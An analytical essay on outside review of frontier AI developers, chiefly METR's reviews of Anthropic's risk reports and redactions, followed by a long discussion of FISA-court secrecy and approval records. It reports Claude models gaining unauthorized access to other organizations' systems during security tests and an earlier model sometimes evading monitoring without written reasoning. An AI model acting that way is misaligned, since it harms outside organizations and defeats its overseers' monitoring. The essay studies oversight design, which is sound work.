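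But the statement covers only information that METR knew about and could not publish. It cannot show that the companies gave METR everything relevant, or that METR correctly judged what was important. Another expert might judge the same passage differently. Because one sentence covers all four companies, readers also cannot tell how much each company removed.

A company may also be unaware of relevant facts in its own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR led it to discover, in August 2026, that the search had missed some, and these contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus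 4.6. Anthropic hadn't known about this case when it wrote its report on the risk from Opus 4.6, and neither had METR when it reviewed that risk in March, so no redaction statement could have warned readers about the omission.

### The October 2026 review

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

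METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe of this kind. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its attempts to train the models to behave well. This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds, because METR's main reason could disappear if the next model is much more capable, even if Anthropic does nothing worse than before.

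Jurkovic and colleagues were harsher about the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. A test that would give the same result whether the risk was low or high adds little to what the reviewers already believed, so their agreement is based mostly on general knowledge of what the models can do.

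The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not share the examples, but they could report this conclusion, which is more useful than a general assurance about redactions. Readers can lower their estimate of the monitoring without learning anything that would help someone evade it.

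Anthropic could have vetoed these criticisms but did not redact any of them. This is some evidence that the company tolerates criticism from a reviewer, at least when the overall verdict is favourable. Nobody outside the company has yet seen how it would treat a finding of high risk.

### Model access, information and time

The value of a reviewer's agreement depends partly on what the reviewer was able to do. In their January 2026 paper on outside evaluations, Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. They were writing about dangerous-capability evaluations, but the same distinctions help in judging a review of a company's own argument.

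Access to the model ranges from sending it prompts, as any customer can, to inspecting and retraining it. An evaluator with little access may mistake a refusal for an inability. If a safeguard blocks every question about pathogens, the test does not show what the model could tell someone who got past it. Subtler abilities may not appear unless someone trains the model to display them. In March, METR criticized Anthropic for not using such training to measure how well Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning. METR's early results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring without writing out any reasoning.

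An evaluator without enough information may run a good test and misread the result. A clean chain of thought is reassuring only if training did not teach the model to keep it clean, which is why Anthropic's corrected answer about training pressure mattered so much. Missing information can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as happened in the flawed experiments on hidden side tasks.

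Evaluators who are short of time usually underestimate a model's abilities, because they may stop before finding the prompts or tools that bring those abilities out fully. Time also limits how many of a company's statements a reviewer can check. METR interviewed only one employee during its first review, which took about ten weeks. By contrast, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking just part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read a description of those systems would probably have missed them.

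By these measures, the October 2026 review drew on narrow evidence, because the reviewers worked only from a document. They expected later reviews to have different terms, since Anthropic had by then offered METR much more.

### Deeper access and heavier redaction

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that because it could not publish everything relevant to safety, outside evaluators could see the unpublished material and publish evidence and conclusions. The company also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

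METR published its first results from high access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

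In that study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to tell readers about the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly what was withheld, which the one-sentence statement in the Frontier Risk Report did not do.

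Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information protects the company's lead, but it could also serve the public if the developers it would have helped are less careful. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive explains a particular cut.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. Readers lose little by relying on a summary of clear evidence, but here they had to rely on METR's judgement of ambiguous evidence.

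An outside reviewer can still correct a company's public account. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about which side of two the speed-up fell on.

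Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had argued in September for more openness than this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions, rather than having to trust the evaluators' judgement. Publishing the evidence also lets them judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

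Cotra concedes that trade secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible. The November study fell well short of the ideal. METR could perhaps have published more if it had accepted less access, as in the lightweight October review, which had no redactions. But it would then have had less information with which to correct the company. This is a reason for anyone designing a closed review body to take the deeper access and bargain hard, in advance, for the right to describe what the public cannot see.

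Deeper access also gives attackers a reason to target the reviewer. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A body that held working attacks or unreleased models would be a far more attractive target.

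### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Until autumn 2026, this kind of outside review happened only when individual companies volunteered for it. On 29 September, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the Trump administration, which uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Anthropic describes the commitment on outside review as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

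The administration has since set deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The four companies other than Nvidia and SpaceX took part in METR's pilot in the spring, so they already have some experience of showing confidential material to an outsider.

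The companies will select and pay their own auditors, which raises familiar doubts about the auditors' independence. Anthropic has published criteria for evaluators, including expertise in testing frontier models and no equity in the company under review, but these do not bind the other five companies.

What the auditors will examine is also unsettled. An auditor normally checks an organization against a standard, while an evaluator may investigate an open question, such as whether a model can evade its monitors. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, allows either. If the auditors look only at internal controls, they could confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without asking whether the test was any good. METR's objections in May and October were mostly about whether the tests were any good. The timetable adds to the difficulty, because the companies must hire their auditors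 a month before the standards for internal controls are due.

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the administration has not announced a deadline for completing an audit. A company could meet it by signing a contract on 31 December and then release several more models before the auditor reported. It is also not settled whether the auditors' findings will go to the public, the government or only the company that hired them. The administration could adopt some terms from METR's agreements, such as the right to publish a conclusion and to tell readers when it depends on redacted evidence. Without such terms, a company could truthfully announce that it had passed an outside audit, and readers would have no way to learn what the auditor had seen or how serious its objections were.

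## Deciding what has to stay secret

Neither the White House accord nor Executive Order 14409 settles what reviewers may tell the public. An evaluation has at least six parts, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others, though people often argue as if the whole evaluation must be either secret or open.

### Six parts of an evaluation

A developer may reasonably want to hide the existence of a review while the model is unannounced, but that reason disappears when the model launches. De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that classification should protect specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She proposes annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided.

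Developers can use the rule or threshold to tell whether they have to submit a model, and everyone else can use it to judge the decision. De Mooy would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the procedure the NSA director follows. A developer could then predict, before finishing a training run, whether the government would want to see the model.

The general design of a test is safe to publish, and outsiders need it to interpret a score, as with the AI Security Institute's network-attack test. The tasks and answers should stay secret while the test is in use.

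Raw results, such as working attacks, have the strongest claim to secrecy, though summary scores are usually harmless.

The conclusion should normally be public, along with the main reasons for it and how confident the reviewers are. METR did this in October when it criticized Anthropic's monitoring without releasing the examples. A delay makes sense if the conclusion would point attackers to an unfixed flaw in a model they can already use. Security researchers similarly often give software vendors a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it.

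The action taken is hard to hide because customers notice when a model disappears, but they may not learn why it did. De Mooy would limit reviewers to a short list of possible outcomes, from clearing the model to restricting it under a named legal power, and require written reasons for each.

| Part | Main reason to withhold | Default | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence of the review | Reveals an unannounced model | Publish by launch | None after launch |
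| Rule or threshold | May help developers avoid review | Publish | Figures that would expose intelligence |
| Method | Spoils the test | Publish the design, withhold the tasks | Release retired tasks if harmless |
| Raw results | May contain working attacks | Withhold, but publish scores | Release more once flaws are fixed |
| Conclusion | May point to an unfixed flaw | Publish with reasons | Delay for a fixed period |
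| Action taken | May expose a vulnerable partner | Publish with its legal basis | Withhold partners' names |

Officials sometimes object that harmless details can become dangerous when combined. An attacker who saw the conclusions for ten successive versions of a model might work out which one had the weakest safeguards. That is a good reason to have one person check each disclosure against everything already published. But the argument can justify withholding almost anything, so anyone who relies on it should have to tell the review body which combination of details is dangerous.

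### Secret facts and secret law

A secret fact concerns a particular case, such as the name of a surveillance target or the prompt that defeated a safeguard. Secret law is a rule, or an official interpretation of a rule, that the people it affects cannot see. Hiding a target's name protects one investigation, but a secret interpretation of a statute affects every later case, and the legislature cannot correct it if it disagrees.

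The surveillance court blurred this distinction because its opinions contained both. It reinterpreted the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act from time to time, "producing a secret body of common law", as the Federation of American Scientists put it in *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*. John Bates, one of the court's judges, acknowledged that several legally significant decisions were still classified. In 2007 the court refused a request from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) for earlier rulings, in only the third public ruling of its 29-year history, according to the ABA Journal's *In Rare Public Opinion, US Spy Court Keeps Prior Rulings Secret*. The ACLU notes that the bulk collection of telephone records, which the court had approved in unpublished opinions, stayed secret for nearly a decade.

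The best defence of secret law is that publishing a legal interpretation can reveal a secret fact. If the court had announced that Section 215 allowed the government to collect almost everyone's phone records, people would have guessed that it was doing so. The programme's secrecy therefore depended on the public misunderstanding the law, which is a serious drawback in a democracy. The argument is even weaker for AI, because knowing that the government reviews any model able to take over a defended network does not tell a hacker how to get or use one.

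The practical answer is usually to release the legal reasoning and black out the facts. Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013) describes a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, to obtain an 86-page opinion. EFF accepted that parts of such opinions should stay secret, but objected to hiding the fact that a court had found the government's conduct unconstitutional.

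### The duty to publish the court's opinions

Before 2015 the government had no general duty to release the court's legal rulings, and it sometimes resisted even when the court wanted them released. Four senators, including Dianne Feinstein, wrote to the court about declassifying more opinions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senators Ask Surveillance Court to Summarize Opinions* reports that Feinstein had said she hoped summaries could be released of opinions that had to stay secret. Later in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of the telephone programme, the court told the Justice Department to prepare some Section 215 opinions for release. Techdirt's *Feds* (2013) reports that the department identified a ruling from that February and asked to keep all of it secret.

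Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The act requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and to publish as much of it as practicable. If even a redacted version would endanger national security, the public is supposed to get an unclassified summary. EFF says the aim is to end the court's ability to keep its decisions secret.

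The Act did not quickly clear the backlog. In October 2016, The Intercept (2016) reported that the ACLU had identified 23 significant opinions still secret. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for surveillance reform, had counted 25 to 30 from 2003 to 2013.

The Act also left publication to the executive branch, whose conduct the opinions may criticize. The ACLU later asked the Supreme Court to recognize a First Amendment right to see the opinions with only necessary redactions, but the justices declined to hear the case, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge*. They also left open whether the surveillance court can release its own opinions or needs the executive's permission, a question that Americans for Prosperity's *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on “secret law”* describes as central to the case.

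### The opinion of 17 March 2026

The duty seemed to work in 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) published a redacted version of the court's March opinion on Section 702 on 12 September.

In the following year's opinion, dated 17 March 2026, the court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702 but found what Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, called "major compliance problems". The Justice Department gave Congress the classified text in April. Wyden wanted the public to see it before Congress voted on renewing Section 702, so he proposed a bill to force its immediate release.

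On 30 April Wyden let a six-week extension of Section 702 pass after the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and Democratic vice chairman, Mark Warner, agreed to ask for publication of the opinion. In their letter, printed in the Congressional Record's *Amending the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2026), they said they expected the release "within 15 days". The administration did not release the opinion by 15 May. On 3 June Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that they could read his classified account of it in a secure room. Senators who read the account could consider it when they voted, but they could not discuss its contents with their constituents.

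The 180-day legal deadline for release passed on 13 September, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Todd Blanche, now Attorney General, had answered "Yes" in July when senators asked in writing whether he would meet it, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, also accused the administration of breaking the law. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the text on 24 November. Neither the opinion nor an official summary is known to have appeared by early December.

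Outsiders know about the ruling from politicians and the press. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), newspapers reported that the FBI, NSA and CIA had used filtering tools to find Americans' communications in Section 702 data. The FBI had used its tool without meeting the legal requirements for such searches, which include recording the reasons and getting approval. VPNLab.io, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the court treated the use of these tools as searches of Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. The government is appealing parts of the decision.

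If those accounts are right, the central issue is what counts as a search under the statute. The government could probably publish the answer to that legal question without naming a target or explaining how the tools work. The *Times* got its account from the administration's unclassified talking points, so officials had already found a way to describe the ruling safely. The opinion may contain details that need protection, but the 2015 Act allows for redactions.

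Partial disclosure has probably misled people in the meantime. Intelligence agencies' fact sheets from March put the FBI's compliance rate for searches of Americans at 98.9% and did not mention the court's findings. The Brennan Center argues that the official counts for 2025 leave out searches made with the tools. A review body would create the same problem if it let a developer publish its good scores and withhold the criticism.

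Section 702 itself has lapsed, so EPIC calls the court's order the only legal document that keeps the programme running. The public cannot read that order. A bill described in PRIA's *S4740* would order the release of the March opinion and require officials to publish significant decisions within 180 days. But officials have already missed one deadline without any automatic consequence. An AI review body would do better to publish its own legal interpretations and let the government request specific redactions by a set date.

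A duty that covers only formal opinions would also leave some secret law unpublished. In April Wyden wrote that several administrations had relied on a secret legal interpretation related to Section 702, separate from the March ruling, which he could not describe publicly. If no court has ruled on that interpretation, the 2015 duty does not apply to it. The AI equivalent would be an internal memo defining "state-of-the-art", so a duty to publish should also cover the reviewers' working definitions.

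### Public thresholds and the problem of gaming

Export controls show that a government can publish a rule while keeping much of the assessment behind it classified. De Mooy points out that US officials have for decades published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so exporters could work out whether they needed a licence without seeing the classified analysis. She suggests a similar system for AI, in which developers could tell from a public measure of computing power or capability when a review applies, and what happens next would depend on classified tests.

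The usual objection to publishing a threshold is that companies will stay just below it. Nvidia did this after the United States restricted exports of chips above published performance levels in October 2022. It designed slower versions for China that fell below the limits, and officials tightened the rules a year later.

AI thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, are easier to get around. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy notes that a developer can structure its training to stay under a threshold, and that more efficient algorithms make the threshold less meaningful over time. Further training after the main run can also add dangerous abilities with little extra compute. She concludes that compute is useful for deciding which models to examine but does not define which are risky.

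A threshold based on capability is harder to game, provided the tests stay secret. Suppose the published rule covers any model that can take over a defended corporate network without help. A developer could avoid review by building a model that cannot do this, which would be a good outcome. It could also make a capable model look weak, but knowing the test tasks would help with that far more than knowing the rule. A developer that knows the exact pass mark might still stop looking for better prompts once its score came close. Reviewers could reduce this risk by running their own tests on models near the pass mark.

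If the largest developers learn the threshold through private briefings, keeping it secret would not stop them from gaming it and would mostly disadvantage the companies left out. The better protection is to let officials update the threshold quickly and call in a model that falls below it when they have specific evidence of danger.

### State and EU rules on confidential filings

California, New York and the European Union publish their rules for which developers or models they cover but keep parts of the filings confidential. The US framework keeps even its definition of a covered model from the public.

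California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. A developer that redacts something must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

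Other filings go only to the state. Developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, along with reports of serious safety incidents. The law exempts these filings from public-records requests, but starting in 2027 the office must publish anonymized annual summaries of the incident reports. The weakness is that developers make their own redactions and nobody routinely checks them. The five-year rule at least preserves the evidence for an investigation.

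New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have given the public a redacted safety protocol and let the state attorney general see it with only the redactions that federal law required. That division is sensible, because protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold information from an official who must keep it confidential. Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amended law puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight.

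The EU AI Act relies more on a regulator that can see everything it needs. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, including American developers, have to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts to test a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that do not comply. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in what they receive. The Commission has to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, but the public has no general right under the Act to see the evaluations and depends on what the regulator chooses to release.

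### Constitutional limits on classifying private research

The US government can classify a benchmark that the NSA built, but it has much less power over research that a private company or university did on its own. The ordinary classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials would need some other legal basis to stop a developer from publishing its own results.

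Congress could try to provide one, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a serious First Amendment obstacle. They conclude that classifying private AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Working instructions for attacking an unpatched hospital network might meet that test, but a model's overall score on a cyber benchmark almost certainly would not.

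Releasing a model raises a different question because much of a model is not written for people to read. Mark and Scher draw on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court treated the program as protected speech. The appeals court distinguished his code from object code, the form that instructs a machine. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to object code, and think the First Amendment probably does not protect them. It probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another. But the *Bernstein* decision is not binding precedent, so the law remains unsettled.

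For this reason they think a licensing system for models is more likely to survive in court than a system for classifying research. Congress would still have to pass a new statute to create it, and they worry that normal rulemaking is too slow for AI.

The closest precedent for classifying private science is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when someone outside government produces it. Few courts have tested these restrictions, partly because prosecuting a leak can reveal more secrets at trial. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Act is therefore a model for a law on AI research, but it gives little assurance that courts would uphold such a law.

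A closed review body can avoid most of this by relying on contracts, such as METR's non-disclosure agreement or the secrecy agreements that government reviewers sign to get a clearance. These agreements bind only the people who sign them, so a university researcher who independently finds the same way around a safeguard can usually publish it.

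## The surveillance court's record of ruling on one side's evidence

A secrecy agreement controls what reviewers may repeat, but it does not ensure that what they hear is accurate. The surveillance court has had this problem since 1978 because it nearly always hears only from the government. Judges and critics have argued for years about its very high approval rate, which is poor evidence for either side. The court's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2017 are better evidence, because in them its judges described how they or their colleagues had approved surveillance programmes that did not work as the government had said.

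### From draft application to signed order

In an ordinary case, an agency such as the FBI wants to monitor a particular person, and a Justice Department lawyer prepares the application. Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the rest of the process in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Except in emergencies, the department sends the court a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute and often calls the department to ask for more facts or raise a concern. The staff lawyer then writes an analysis for the judge on duty that week, which identifies any weaknesses and may recommend a shorter authorization or a special reporting requirement.

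The judge reads the draft and the analysis and forms a provisional view, and the staff lawyer passes it on to the government. The government can then add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, proceed with the request unchanged or withdraw it. If there is a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer attends with a witness from the agency. The department files the final version, signed by senior officials, only after these exchanges. The judge can sign the proposed order, rewrite it, add conditions or refuse it with written reasons. The court keeps the staff analysis and the judge's notes so that whoever handles a renewal can see the earlier doubts.

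The court spends more time reviewing whole programmes. For Section 702, the government has usually submitted a draft about a month before the final version, and several staff lawyers examine it. The judge must write an opinion. If the procedures are deficient, the judge orders the government to correct them within 30 days or stop the collection.

Most of the bargaining is therefore informal. Walton wrote that the staff spoke to government lawyers every day by secure telephone and met them from once or twice a month to two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) observed that this exposed the court to the charge of working "hand in glove" with the lawyers whose requests it was judging.

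In an ordinary application, the court's staff lawyer is the closest thing the government has to an opponent, but also tells the government what it must do to win approval. This can improve a weak application, since an agent who has to find another fact may discover that it does not exist. But staff who talk only to the government may come to share its assumptions, and outsiders cannot tell whether a telephone call with the government led to better evidence or only better wording.

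### The approval figures

The yearly figures in EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022* add up to 35,333 applications from 1979 to 2013. The court, which critics called a rubber stamp, rejected 12 of them in whole or in part, about one in 2,900, and none before 2003.

Walton replied that these statistics counted only final applications. They left out drafts the government had changed or withdrawn, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. The court had begun keeping its own count and found that 24.4% of matters from July to September 2013 involved substantive changes resulting from its questions or actions. Walton acknowledged that it "can be a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it.

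He also compared the court with those that hear requests for criminal wiretaps, where judges had refused only five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012. The comparison shows that high approval rates are not peculiar to secret courts. It is weaker evidence that the review is good, because judges in criminal wiretap hearings also hear only one side. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the 24.4% figure was "practically useless" unless one knew what kind of resistance the court had offered, and he doubted that the resistance was very forceful.

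Since 2015, Congress has required the federal courts to publish their own annual counts, which appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The counts include draft applications that the government dropped after hearing that the court would not approve them. The first report, for the last seven months of 2015, recorded five denials. The table covers applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches. Its figures come from EPIC's compilation up to 2022, the Administrative Office's reports for 2023 and 2024, and a letter to Congress from the Department of Justice (2026) for 2025.

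| Year | Applications | Modified | Denied in part or in full | Share modified or denied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,485 | 310 | 34 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 353 | 71 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 245 | 67 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 224 | 53 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 121 | 34 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 97 | 23 | 31% |
| 2022 | 358 | 87 | 23 | 31% |
| 2023 | 329 | 71 | 14 | 26% |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
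| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 18 | 39% |

The court's record looks very different depending on how requests are counted. By the Justice Department's method, which starts with final applications, the court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified only eight. Defenders of the court could cite the 39% and critics the 250 approvals, though both figures come from the same letter.

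Comparisons over time are also risky because the counting method changed. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected more applications in 2017 than in its whole earlier history, but much of the apparent increase came from the new method. EPIC thinks the older figures probably understated modifications and denials by a wide margin.

Even the newer counts omit cases in which the court's questions led the government to supply more facts, though getting those facts may be the most valuable thing the judges do. The Administrative Office counts an order as modified if the court shortens it, adds a reporting requirement or changes the description of a target. Applications fell by more than four-fifths between 2016 and 2025, and the agencies may have dropped their weakest cases or moved some surveillance to other legal powers.

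The court does sometimes deny applications on the merits. In January 2025 it denied one because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities the government wanted to monitor, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ODNI Releases January 2025 FISC Opinion on FISA Title I*. The court had appointed an amicus in that case.

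### Why an approval rate cannot settle the argument

Suppose the government files 1,000 applications, of which 50 are defective, and the court refuses every defective application it catches and no others. A careless court that catches 10% of them will refuse five applications and approve 99.5%. A careful court that catches 90% will refuse 45 and approve 95.5%. A newspaper would call both approval rates suspiciously high, but the careless court approves 45 defective applications and the careful court approves five.

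Now suppose that Justice Department lawyers find 40 of the 50 defective applications and drop them before filing.

| | Court catches 10% of defects | Court catches 90% of defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No screening: 1,000 filed, 50 defective | 99.5% approved; 45 defective orders | 95.5% approved; 5 defective orders |
| Screening: 960 filed, 10 defective | 99.9% approved; 9 defective orders | 99.1% approved; 1 defective order |

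The careful court approves 99.1% of applications when screening is good, almost the same rate as a careless court with no screening. An outsider could not tell from these rates alone which system had produced one defective order and which had produced 45. Modification rates are no more informative, since a high rate could result from strict judges or poor drafts.

Measuring how well the court screens applications requires checking a sample of approved ones against the underlying evidence. The Justice Department's inspector general did this for the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

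The example also assumes that each defect affects only one application. In a large programme, the government may repeat the same mistake in every renewal, and the court can then approve a long run of defective applications, as it did with telephone records.

### Bulk telephone records, 2006 to 2009

After the attacks of September 2001, the government began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. The surveillance court approved the programme under Section 215 on 24 May 2006 and renewed it about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things*. Phone companies supplied daily records of which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said.

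Section 215 required reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Nearly all the records collected concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything. The government argued in a legal memorandum that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could find terrorists' calls only by searching everyone's. The court approved the collection, but emptywheel's *Working Thread on FISA Order Opinion* (2013) points out that the 2006 order repeated none of this analysis. A later judge or member of Congress could not have learned from the order why the court thought such a broad reading of "relevant" was right.

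The judges also deferred to the government on whether the programme was necessary, accepting its word without testing it independently. When the court renewed the programme in December 2008, it relied on the NSA's statement that access to the records was "vital" to its counterterrorism work.

In return for this trust, the court required analysts to search the records only with telephone numbers that they had reason to associate with particular terrorist groups. The standard was "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning that an analyst had to be able to point to facts supporting the suspicion. These limits mattered a great deal to the court's decision. Walton later wrote that collecting so many innocent people's records would ordinarily have been enough for a judge to refuse the application.

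On 15 January 2009 the government notified the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's order of 2 March 2009, the NSA kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts and automatically compared the list with incoming telephone records every day. The daily comparisons had been going on since the first approval in 2006. On the date of the notice, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the court's standard.

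The government had told the court something different in August 2006, when it reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that all the foreign ones met the standard. It wrote that the domestic ones either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a number that met the standard. It included a similar description in every later report.

The NSA mostly blamed confusion. An NSA lawyer had drafted the description and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The draft's reviewers used the same terms to mean different things. The NSA told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. It also said some staff had thought the rule applied only to "archived" data, not to newly arrived records. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity".

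There were other violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts who didn't realize which database they were in searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained the analysts and changed its software, but two analysts used another 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. In February 2009, the NSA discovered that its use of a second automated tool had also violated the rule since 2006.

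Walton concluded that the NSA had violated the limits so often that this part of the programme "has never functioned effectively". He wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government to police such a large programme, which required confidence in the government's efforts, and that the court no longer had that confidence.

### What the court ordered in 2009

The government had asked the court not to change its order, arguing that it had already taken significant steps to fix the problem. Walton refused. He let the NSA keep collecting the records but barred its analysts from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each search. The NSA could search without approval only when there was an imminent threat to someone's life, and the government then had to inform the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

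Walton also required the government to report on a full technical review of the system and to swear that it had tested its fixes successfully. Senior officials had to explain in sworn statements why the programme was worth continuing. The government's evidence so far was 275 reports to the FBI, which had led to three preliminary investigations. Walton remarked that merely opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant.

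Yet he did not stop the collection, partly because the government had repeatedly described it as vital. He had lost confidence in the NSA's account of how it used the records, but he still gave weight to how much it said it needed them. This was reasonably defensible, because wrongly ending the programme might have helped a terrorist escape detection, while a ban on searching protected most of the privacy interest and was easy to reverse. But the court had been approving the programme for three years, and the government had not made a strong case for its value.

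The NSA reported more violations that spring, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court later restored the agency's access and by 2013 considered the old problems resolved.

Checking a few entries would have exposed the alert-list problem. If the list's makeup was always the same as in January 2009, a random check of three numbers would have had about a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that failed the standard. Instead, the judges received a written description every few months from people who had misunderstood the system.

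### The legal opinion of 2013 and the appeals ruling of 2015

Edward Snowden leaked one of the secret orders, and newspapers published it in June 2013. On 29 August, more than seven years after first approving the programme, the surveillance court issued its first full opinion on why it was lawful. A 2008 opinion had addressed the narrower question of how Section 215 fitted with another law on communications records. The 2013 opinion cited earlier rulings on other kinds of bulk collection, but emptywheel found no reference in it to an earlier ruling that explained why the court had approved this programme.

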